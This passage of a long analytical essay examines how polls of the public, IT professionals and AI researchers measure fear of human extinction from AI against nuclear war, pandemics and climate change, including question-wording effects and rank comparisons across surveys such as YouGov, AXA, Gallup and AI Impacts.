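The poll also asked about likelihood, but its published results can't settle the matter. About half of Americans (51%) thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, while 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end it. These answers could be consistent, because the question about nuclear weapons apparently had no time limit and someone might expect them to end humanity in two thousand years. Another 19% were unsure about the next thousand years. Asking about extinction in general, and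 then about each cause, with the same time limit would be a fair test.

Support theory describes this result better. "The end of the human race" is vague, and naming nuclear weapons gives people something definite to react to. The theory mainly predicts that the parts of an event will add up to more than the whole. YouGov's result is stronger, because more people were concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons alone than about extinction in general. The order of the questions may have contributed, since YouGov asked the general question before mentioning any cause. If it had asked again after people had considered nine possible causes, more than 43% might have said they were concerned.

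Older research on nuclear war also suggests that naming a danger brings out worry that people don't usually feel. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies. People typically reported fear and worry when researchers asked directly about their emotions, but most seldom thought about nuclear war, even though people in one Pittsburgh survey put the chance of one in their lifetime at a third, on average, and most Americans didn't expect to survive one. Similarly, the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in 2023 and the 46% who were concerned about AI may not have been thinking about those dangers before they were asked.

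The difference between 46% and 43% for AI is small enough to be due to chance, so AI is a poor example of the effect. Nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change all show it more clearly.

### Did earlier questions push the answers up?

The first YouGov poll of April 2023 drew criticism because its question about AI and extinction came third. People had already answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Either question could have made them anxious.

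YouGov responded with the second poll a few days later. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. It also asked about eight other causes and let people say that a cause was impossible, which 10% did for AI. Again, 46% were concerned about AI, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the first poll.

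This is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of question order, because the polls used separate samples and differed in several ways at once. Removing the alarming questions may have lowered concern about AI, while asking first about the end of humanity may have raised it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Even if they didn't, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, because the margin of error for the difference between the polls is about 3 points.

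Support for a six-month pause fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% among people who saw the same wording in the second. That drop is larger than chance would normally produce with about 330 people per version, so something other than the wording changed the answers. It may have been the position of the question, the sample or the news, since the first poll came soon after an open letter calling for a pause. If one of these could shift support by 8 points within days, the extinction result may have stayed stable partly by luck.

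In the second poll, YouGov tested the wording of the pause question by randomly assigning people to one of three versions. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the supporters' arguments and 60% with arguments from both sides. These differences could easily be due to chance. YouGov could have tested the order of the extinction questions in the same way.

#### Two ways to be concerned about a possibility

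Critics also objected that asking how concerned people are about a "possibility" mixes up how likely it seems with how bad it would be. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is almost impossible could still answer "very concerned", meaning that it would be terrible if everyone died. The critics expected this to raise the figure slightly.

The other eight causes suggest that the effect is small. Concern ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons, even though all nine causes would have the same outcome, the end of humanity. If people were mainly saying how bad that would be, concern should have been about equally high for each, so most people must have taken likelihood into account. And 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, close to the 46% who were concerned about it.

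Another weakness is that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, which Kalton and Schuman describe, 30% of respondents gave an opinion on proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, that share fell to 10% or less. In April 2023 many Americans had probably never considered whether AI might kill everyone, so some of the 46% were presumably making up an answer on the spot. This doesn't necessarily bias the result, since in most of the experiments screening out people without an opinion didn't significantly change how the remaining answers divided.

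Agree-or-disagree questions have a more predictable bias, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. When Schuman and Presser presented the statement that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, 59.6% agreed. When they presented the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed, though both answers express the same view. That tendency could have inflated the 70% of American voters who agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If the poll had used the opposite statement, probably fewer than 70% would have disagreed.

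### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would survey one sample at one time and randomly assign each person one form of the question. One group would answer an open question, and others would choose one cause from a list, choose up to three, or rate each cause separately. Every version would use the same label for AI and the same time limit. A fifth group could choose from a shorter list that keeps AI but omits asteroids, bees and solar flares. This would show how much AI's share falls when the list includes causes that people wouldn't have thought of themselves.

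Each group would need about 770 people, or some 3,900 in all, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 12% and 17%. That is less than a fifth of the 20,810 people in YouGov's first April 2023 poll. Sorting the open answers would add to the cost. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, notes that list questions came to dominate surveys because of this expense, not because of any proof that open questions measure opinion badly.

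Asking the same people every version would be cheaper but less reliable, because an early list would suggest answers to a later open question. Yeager and colleagues asked everyone in their telephone survey both versions in random order, but to avoid this problem they analysed only each person's answer to the version they heard first.

The experiment could also show whether the form of the question changes *who* picks AI. In Schuman and Presser's job experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. The slight tendency of people on the right to choose AI might likewise appear with some forms of the question and not others.

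It couldn't show which figure for AI is correct. Kalton and Schuman explain that researchers can check answers about facts against records, but an opinion has no independent true value to compare with. They also report indirect evidence that well-made lists sometimes classify people better than open questions do, so the open result shouldn't automatically be treated as the correct one.

No pollster appears to have run this experiment on AI and other threats to humanity. Rethink Priorities asked the same people which cause of extinction was most likely and how likely AI was to cause extinction, but it didn't ask how likely the other causes were. The Observatory collected open answers from its participants but asked them for probabilities only for AI. Ipsos changed the options on its list of catastrophes between surveys, but it didn't randomly assign people to the old and new versions.

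## AI among national threats and political priorities

Pollsters ask about human extinction fairly rarely, and more often ask which dangers threaten a country or society over the next few years, or which problems matter most today. AI ranks very differently on these last two questions. In 2026, people in 19 countries ranked it second among 20 future risks to society, but when Gallup asked Americans in July to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1% mentioned technology.

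### Threat lists that leave AI out

Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025) draws on a 25-country survey that covered five threats: false information online, terrorism, the global economy, climate change and infectious diseases. The list did not include AI or war. Of 3,605 American adults, 70% called false information a major threat to the country, 61% said the same of terrorism and 51% of climate change.

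More Americans see false information as a major threat than see climate change as one. The survey didn't ask about AI, so it could rank anywhere from first to last. Leaving it out probably didn't distort the other results, because people rated each threat separately. If they had picked from a list, those who would have named AI would have had to choose another threat. Some worry about AI may also be included in the 70% who called false information a major threat, since AI makes it easy to produce fake pictures and articles.

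The World Risk Poll, which the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation runs with Gallup, has the widest reach of any such survey. According to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), Gallup interviewed 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories in 2025, using random samples in nearly all of them. But the ten risks in the foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) are everyday ones such as traffic accidents, drinking water and wildfires.

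The same poll has an open question about the greatest risk to people's safety in daily life. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the categories used to sort the answers. The closest to AI is "Internet/technology related risks", which would also cover online fraud. The 2021 poll included a question on whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the country over the next 20 years. The climate change question was whether it was a very serious threat, a somewhat serious threat or not a threat at all. The two scales are too different to rank one danger against the other, and the 2023 and 2025 questionnaires have no question on AI.

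### Threat lists that include AI

For the insurer AXA's annual *Future Risks Report* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries and 4,345 risk experts in 62 countries and regions. Each person ranked five of 20 emerging risks by their potential impact on society in the next five to ten years. The public put climate change first and AI second, up from seventh in 2025. The experts put AI first, up from fourth.

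L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), a French magazine article, reports that 89% of the "experts" work at the insurer AXA. It also reports that AXA changed both the panel and the list of risks this year, which makes AI's rise hard to interpret. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) describes a list of 25 risks. If AXA merged or dropped risks that used to rank above AI, AI could have climbed without anyone becoming more worried about it.

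AXA's category, "AI and big data", covers much more than the danger of AI killing people. Among members of the public who chose it, 34% cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data, and 30% cited jobs, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). Someone with these worries could rank AI second in AXA's survey but leave it off a list of extinction causes.

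Ranks also don't show how close the risks are. Climate change came first in every age group, but according to L'ADN only 18% of people aged 65 and over, and 13% of those under 45, ranked it first. With answers spread across 20 risks, a few percentage points could separate second place from seventh.

The ranking also varies by country. El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026) reports that the Spanish public ranked AI only eighth, but that 75% of Spaniards feel vulnerable to it, compared with 67% worldwide. L'ADN describes the equivalent figure for climate change as a share of those who chose that risk. If AXA calculated the AI figure the same way, the 75% covers only Spaniards who chose AI, so the results probably don't show a large gap between fear and priority.

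#### The Munich Security Index

The Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on foreign and defence policy, commissions a survey that uses a more elaborate score. For the *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), pollsters questioned 11,099 people in November 2025, about 1,000 in each of 11 countries: the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and a group the index calls BICS (Brazil, India, China and South Africa).

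People rated 32 risks to their own country in five ways: how great the risk is overall, how bad the damage would be, how soon it is likely to happen, whether it will grow in the next year, and how prepared the country is. The index converts each average to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more danger, then adds the five and doubles the total to get a score out of 100.

A danger that seems far off therefore loses points, however severe it would be. If people's answers give a risk 2 out of 10 for nearness instead of 8, its score falls by 12 points. In Britain, 12 points separated the third-ranked risk from the fourteenth.

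The table compares AI's rank with those of the other three threats. The surveys use different labels for war, so the war column gives the closest item from each. The AXA ranks for 2025 come from Atlas Magazine (2025), and a dash marks a rank that AXA's summary doesn't include.

| Survey | AI | Climate change | Pandemic | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA public, 2025 (25 risks) | 7th | 1st | 5th | 6th (geopolitical instability) |
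| AXA public, 2026 (20 risks) | 2nd | 1st | – | 7th (geopolitical instability) |
| AXA experts, 2026 (20 risks) | 1st | 2nd | below 10th | 3rd (geopolitical instability) |
| Munich, G7, 2025 (32 risks) | 17th | 6th | 24th | 23rd (use of nuclear weapons) |
| Munich, BICS, 2025 (32 risks) | 18th | 1st | 14th | 26th (use of nuclear weapons) |

The experts' full top ten, without pandemics, appears in a South Korean news report, *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험* by 이 (2026).

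In the G7 countries, AI ranks above both nuclear weapons and pandemics, whereas in polls about extinction it ranks below both. The difference makes sense given the question, since few people in Canada or Italy expect a nuclear attack on their country soon, while AI is already affecting their work and the news they read. Climate change ranks above AI in every row except the one for AXA's experts.

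AI has also risen in the G7 rankings, from 29th in 2021. Over the same period, a future pandemic fell from sixth to 24th, presumably because COVID-19 was fading from memory. But in YouGov's British polls on human extinction, the share choosing a pandemic barely changed. Recent experience seems to affect what people fear for their country more than what they think could end humanity.

### How few people put AI first

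In The Argument's poll of American voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Most of those who put AI in their top two did not think extinction by AI was likely.

The Argument also reports that 25% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, about nine in ten voters who expected extinction put two other issues ahead of AI.

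The same arithmetic suggests that most voters who make AI a priority don't expect it to cause extinction. They may be thinking of jobs, schools or data centres.

AI ranks even lower when the question is open-ended. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name "the most important problem facing this country today". In its poll of 1–19 July, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classes as "Advancement of computers/technology", which is presumably where answers about AI go. This category hasn't risen above 1% in any month since November 2025. A few answers may be counted elsewhere, since someone who fears losing a job to AI might just say "unemployment".

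Americans rarely name AI as the most important problem, but they rarely name climate change or disease either, so this doesn't show that they are unusually relaxed about AI. In July, 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change, and fewer than 0.5% named diseases. Yet in Pew's survey a year earlier, 51% had called climate change a major threat to the country, so the gap between fearing a danger and calling it the most important problem is at least as wide for climate change as for AI.

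Other countries show much the same pattern. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers adults in 107 countries and areas, the leading answers concerned the economy, work, government and safety. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, and that Americans were unusual in naming politics most often.

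In June 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). People considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AXA's respondents ranked AI much higher a year later, but they were judging future risks to society rather than comparing AI with their own present troubles.

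### Agreeing that AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war

Senior figures in the field endorsed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the statement, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

As in YouGov's poll on the same statement, people could agree with it without thinking AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. Rethink Priorities points out that readers might take "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important, in roughly the same class, or merely one of the world's priorities.

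To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes, allowing a comment to fit more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
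| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

These are shares of the people who disagreed, so the 36% is only about 11% of the whole sample. Many of these people objected more to the comparison than to the idea that AI is dangerous. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", and others thought it deserved attention but not at that level. Some of them might have agreed with a statement that left out the comparison, but it might also have lost the support of people who agreed because the mention of nuclear war and pandemics made the risk sound serious.

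Climate change came up especially often, although the statement doesn't mention it. Because people had to think of it themselves, these comments are better evidence of a competing concern than those about pandemics and nuclear war. Among people who disagreed, younger people were also more likely than older ones to cite other priorities (43.3% and 27.8%), which fits the tendency of younger Americans to worry more about the climate.

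### Plans for every danger

YouGov asks Britons which possible causes of extinction the government should be preparing realistic contingency plans for, and respondents can say yes to all of them.

| Danger | 2016 | Early 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 76% | 79% | 88% |
| Pandemic | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| Climate change | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| Robots / AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |

The 2016 figures for the first three dangers are calculated from the changes that YouGov reported in 2022. Support for planning against AI rose by 37 points in under seven years, more than for any of the other dangers. It was 49 points below support for planning against nuclear war in 2016, and 24 points below by 2023.

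The share of Britons who chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction also rose, but only from 5% to 17%. So in 2023 at least 47% wanted a plan for AI without choosing it as one of the most likely causes. It is sensible to want a plan for a danger that seems unlikely but serious. YouGov found that about as many people wanted plans for meteorites (62%) and for volcanoes or tsunamis (64%) as for AI.

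The question doesn't mention money or what the government would have to give up, so respondents could support a plan without considering any trade-offs. The 64% therefore shows that most people no longer think planning for AI is silly, but it doesn't measure how much they would sacrifice for it.

### Why fear doesn't become a priority

None of these surveys asked people why they fear AI but don't rank it first. At least four explanations are possible, but the evidence for each is indirect.

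#### Shallow belief

In The Argument's poll, people who thought extinction from AI was likely were about as likely as others to put AI in their top two issues. Perhaps many people who call extinction likely don't really believe it, since someone who truly expected AI to kill their children would presumably rank it above prices or immigration.

Climate change is a problem for this explanation. Many Americans have firmly believed in its dangers for decades, yet only 1% name it in answer to Gallup's open question. A low priority therefore isn't good evidence that a belief is shallow.

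The British figures are somewhat better evidence that many people's views weren't very settled, because support for planning against AI rose by about 20 points between early 2022 and mid-2023. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, also thinks that Americans are still forming their opinions on AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a related explanation, citing research in which people who are reminded of death become defensive and push the subject away. On this account, people may really hold the belief but avoid thinking about it. However, nuclear war also involves mass death, and it prompted large protest movements. Trippenbach and colleagues respond that people in the 1950s and 1960s remembered bombed cities, so they could picture a nuclear war in a way that nobody can yet picture a disaster caused by AI. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

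#### More pressing concerns

People may have more urgent things to worry about. Gallup's worldwide study supports this, since it found that daily experience shapes what people call their country's biggest problem more than outside indicators do. More urgent worries would also explain why climate change and disease rank as low as AI in the American results.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk (the danger of extinction or a similar permanent disaster) had the least in every demographic group. The researchers think this is partly because people engage more easily with problems they can relate to their own lives. But the test measured what might move people to act, and people can believe a message without acting on it.

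The comments on the Center for AI Safety's statement support this explanation less than they seem to. The people who thought other priorities mattered more mostly named nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which are global dangers rather than everyday concerns. AI probably competes with both kinds of issue, but a poll that asks for the top one or two issues can't separate the two effects.

#### No visible remedy

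People might also leave AI off their list of priorities because they don't think politicians can do anything about it. YouGov found in 2023 that 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Of the experts who chose AI in AXA's latest survey, only 9% thought the authorities were well prepared for it.

Distrust of the authorities doesn't seem to determine how people rank threats. In AXA's 2025 survey, about as many of the public thought the authorities were prepared for AI (33%) as for climate change (32%), yet the public ranked climate change first and AI seventh. Among the experts, confidence in the authorities on AI hardly changed (7% in 2023, 11% in 2025 and 9% in 2026), while AI rose from fourth place to first.

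Many people seem to think that something can be done. L'ADN reports that in 2023, 70% of the public in AXA's survey thought it necessary to halt AI research. In 2026, 85% believed that prevention could at least partly avert the risks that worried them most. The 2026 figure covers all 20 risks, so the figure for AI alone may be lower.

#### A distant danger

The remaining possibility is that people believe in the danger but expect it much later. This explanation has the most direct support because some people gave it as their reason. Of those who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, 21.6% wrote that AI wasn't a threat yet, and several added that climate change was a nearer one. Rethink Priorities noted that many of them seemed to think this was reason enough to disagree, as if nobody needed to prepare for a danger in advance.

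Specialists make a similar distinction. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts ranked harm from AI 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts from universities, business, government and other organisations about 33 risks in August and September 2025. They aren't the general public, but their answers show how much the time frame can change AI's rank.

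Yeager and colleagues' 2009 experiment showed the same among ordinary Americans. The share naming global warming or the environment rose from 1% to 25% when the question asked about future problems instead of today's. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI, although it would take only one extra question in a survey like Gallup's.

Distance in time can't be the whole explanation. In AXA's survey, 48% of the people who chose AI described it as a fast-emerging risk, and their main worries, jobs and misuse of data, are present-day problems. The explanation fits the fear of extinction better than fears about AI in general.

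Lakshya Jain of The Argument thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. As an example, The Argument notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

The events of late 2026 offer a chance to test this. The Argument's poll ended in June and Gallup's in mid-July, before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems and before September's warnings about extinction. If people had been ignoring AI because it seemed far away, its share should rise in the next round of both polls. If people are now more afraid of AI but still name the economy and politics, competition from more pressing concerns would be the better explanation.

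## What IT professionals and AI researchers say

The surveys show no clear difference in fear of AI between people who work with computers and everyone else. Their expertise could make them more afraid or less, since they know both what AI can do and how often it fails. The surveys also rarely cover other threats, so they give little evidence of where these people would rank AI.

News reports often treat IT and software workers, technology managers and AI researchers as one group. Most IT and software workers use AI rather than build it. Technology managers, such as chief information officers (CIOs), decide which systems their organisations buy. AI researchers study or develop AI, but many work on narrow problems, such as recognising objects in images, and have no special knowledge of extinction risk.

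### People who have worked in the technology industry

The best comparison with the general public comes from a YouGov poll of 2,177 American citizens, conducted between 18 February and 1 March 2026. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

YouGov's article doesn't give the number of tech workers in the sample. If a tenth of the sample worked in tech, that would be about 218 people, and their result would have a margin of error of at least 6.6 points. Even if half the sample had worked in tech, which is implausible, chance could explain the gap.

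Tech workers were also more likely to be *un*concerned (51%, compared with 45% of all adults), because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, tech workers were slightly less likely to be concerned (about 46%, compared with about 48% of all adults).

The question doesn't name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of other technologies, such as nuclear weapons or laboratory-made viruses. The group is also loosely defined. It includes people who left the industry long ago, and presumably accountants and salespeople at software companies, but not someone who has only ever looked after a hospital's computers.

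The groups differed more in what they expected. Of those who had worked in tech, 54% thought a technology was likely to eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all adults. So tech workers may expect more from AI without being more afraid of it.

### IT staff and software developers

Spiceworks Ziff Davis, which runs websites for IT staff, surveyed 1,400 IT professionals on four continents in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Nextgov's *49% of Tech Pros Believe AI Poses 'Existential Threat' to Humanity* (2022) reports that 49% said innovations in AI could lead to human extinction. That is a high figure for 2022, but even someone who puts the chance at one in a million can agree that AI "could" lead to extinction.

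The software company SolarWinds got a lower figure for a milder outcome, with 25% of IT professionals saying that AI tools *will* eventually pose a threat to society, according to Digitalisation World's *Less than half of IT professionals have a positive view of AI*. The wording probably explains part of the gap, because it would be odd if twice as many IT professionals expected extinction as expected a threat to society. But the two companies also surveyed different people at different times.

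Surveys of software developers are much larger. *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018) reports that more than 100,000 people took that year's survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One question asked which of four aspects of AI was the most dangerous. Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* (2018) reports that about 28% chose algorithms making important decisions and 19.8% chose the automation of jobs. About 28% chose AI surpassing human intelligence, and the fourth option was changing definitions of fairness.

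With four options, random answers would give each about 25%, so 28% choosing superhuman AI doesn't indicate much agreement that it is the main danger. AI could surpass human intelligence without killing anyone, and 23.3% of developers picked the same prospect as the most exciting aspect of AI. ADTmag (2018) reports that nearly 73% were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers.

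Five years later, JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, asked developers whether they worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be hostile to humans. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Only 19% agreed, while 43% disagreed and 37% did neither. The respondents had chosen to continue after the main survey, so they were probably more interested in AI than most developers. The word "hostile" may have lowered the figure, since an AI system could do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, without being hostile.

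More recent surveys of developers are mostly about AI at work. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) covers trust in AI tools. JetBrains reported in 2025 that developers' fears centred on losing control, but the question was about AI in coding, not the loss of control that safety researchers worry about.

*The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) describes a survey that asked web developers about AI's wider effects. Job loss ranked first, and military use and environmental damage also ranked high. Greif thinks news about the Pentagon's use of AI may have contributed to the concern about military use. All the options were risks from AI, so the survey can't show whether developers worry more about AI than about nuclear war.

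These samples are also self-selected. Our World in Data notes that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the site's survey. The web developers' survey had 7,258 responses, but beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes a warning that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use AI and care about it.

No large survey of developers or IT staff appears to have asked them to compare AI with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

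### Technology managers

Two small polls of managers do mention other threats. Both come from Gartner, which sells technology research and advice, and its online community for technology leaders.

In one, 126 members voted on whether it was alarmist to treat human extinction from AI as a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war. Gartner's *Is it alarmist to consider AI-induced human extinction a global priority* gives these results:

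| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| No, it is not alarmist | 48% |
| Not sure | 20% |
| Yes, it is alarmist | 18% |
| AI should have a higher priority | 10% |
| AI is important, but not on the same level | 3% |
| AI should have a lower priority | 2% |

The answer options overlap. Someone who wants AI to have a higher priority than pandemics and nuclear war presumably doesn't think the comparison is alarmist, so about 58% accepted the comparison. Only 10%, or about 13 people, placed AI above the other two threats. The other 48% accepted the comparison without having to rank the threats.

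The voters were self-selected. The page had 921 views, or roughly seven for every vote, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to vote than those who found the question silly or dull. The vote therefore shows that about 60 people in a community of technology leaders were willing to say, at least anonymously, that the comparison with nuclear war wasn't alarmist, but it doesn't show how common that opinion is among technology managers.

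The other poll is more informative because it used the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which pollsters have also put to the public. Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* reports that 67% of 114 CIOs completely or somewhat agreed with the statement, and 20% disagreed. The level of agreement falls between those in US public polls by Rethink Priorities (59%) and YouGov (70%), so there is no sign that CIOs take the risk more or less seriously than other people.

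The same CIOs weren't very worried. When asked how concerned they were about AI as an "existential threat to humanity", 72% said slightly or moderately and 19% said not at all, leaving at most 9% who were more concerned than that. Since 67% agreed with the statement, at least 58% agreed with it but were no more than moderately concerned. Most (69%) expected AI to be good for humanity during their lifetimes.

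### AI researchers

The results of the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on extinction. In a University College London survey, 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry about AI. In a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%.

| | University College London | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
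| Date | June–July 2024 | October 2023 |
| Researchers | 4,260 authors of AI papers posted online | 2,778 authors published at six leading conferences and journals |
| Question | The one thing that most worries them about AI | The probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Result | 3% named existential risk | Median answer of 5% |

The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so their closeness is a coincidence. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry most about false information, which is already spreading.

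#### One worry in their own words

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked 16th, at 3.4%.

That figure looks less negligible next to the highest, which is only 10.6%. When people can name only one worry out of dozens, every worry gets a low share.

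The figure also depends on how the answers were sorted. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk, but there were separate categories for worries about keeping AI under control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%. A broader definition would probably give a somewhat lower figure, perhaps 10%, because one answer could count in several categories and not all of these answers were about catastrophe. Most researchers would still have named something else.

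O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first among the problems with AI, but it doesn't show that the rest consider extinction unlikely, because the question wasn't about likelihood.

Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public was. 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. But when both groups chose harms from a list, they had the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

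Researchers' worries varied with their expectations about AGI. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or control as their worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who doubted that it was inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

#### A probability

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the AI Impacts results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each researcher received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

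In the first version, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause this, and the median answer was 5%. The second covered only cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The third set a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

The second version covers fewer cases than the first, so its probability should be no higher. But the randomly chosen group that answered it gave a higher median answer. Describing how AI might cause a disaster apparently made the disaster seem more likely, as support theory predicts. Expertise in AI doesn't seem to prevent this effect.

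Almost all the researchers also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of highly advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, lower than the 16.2% in the first version of the extinction question. The mean may be lower partly because giving one outcome a high probability left less for the others, but the question also described the outcome differently.

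The researchers' answers varied around the median of 5%. Between 41% and 51% put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. In the other survey, only 3% named existential risk, though the form of the question could account for much of the difference.

The two surveys' results are more alike on which problems deserve the most concern. In both, researchers worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI escaping control, as did the American public in Quinnipiac's poll. AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers to rate 11 possible problems with AI over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh when the problems were ranked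 by the share who said "extreme".

#### Criticism of the AI Impacts survey

Researchers, including some whom AI Impacts invited to take part, have criticized the probability question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. Dietterich declined to take part, partly because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, objecting that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Van Erven thought this drew attention away from more urgent problems.

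O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many of these points in *FAQ* (2025). Grace argues that people often claim nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses can show whether this is true. Grace doesn't treat the guesses as reliable forecasts and acknowledges that they change with the wording.

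Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the three versions of the extinction question, which don't tell people to assume that such machines will exist. The medians for those versions were no lower, so the assumption probably didn't cause the 5% figure. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because two researchers who both write 5% may be imagining completely different events, and the survey results don't show the difference.

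Some critics also suspect that the survey attracted people who were already worried. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

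Grace has fairly strong evidence against a large bias of this kind. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction.

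That last result doesn't rule out an effect of the wording, though, because people who have hardly considered a subject may be the easiest to influence. Grace mentions an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than without this prompting. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers.

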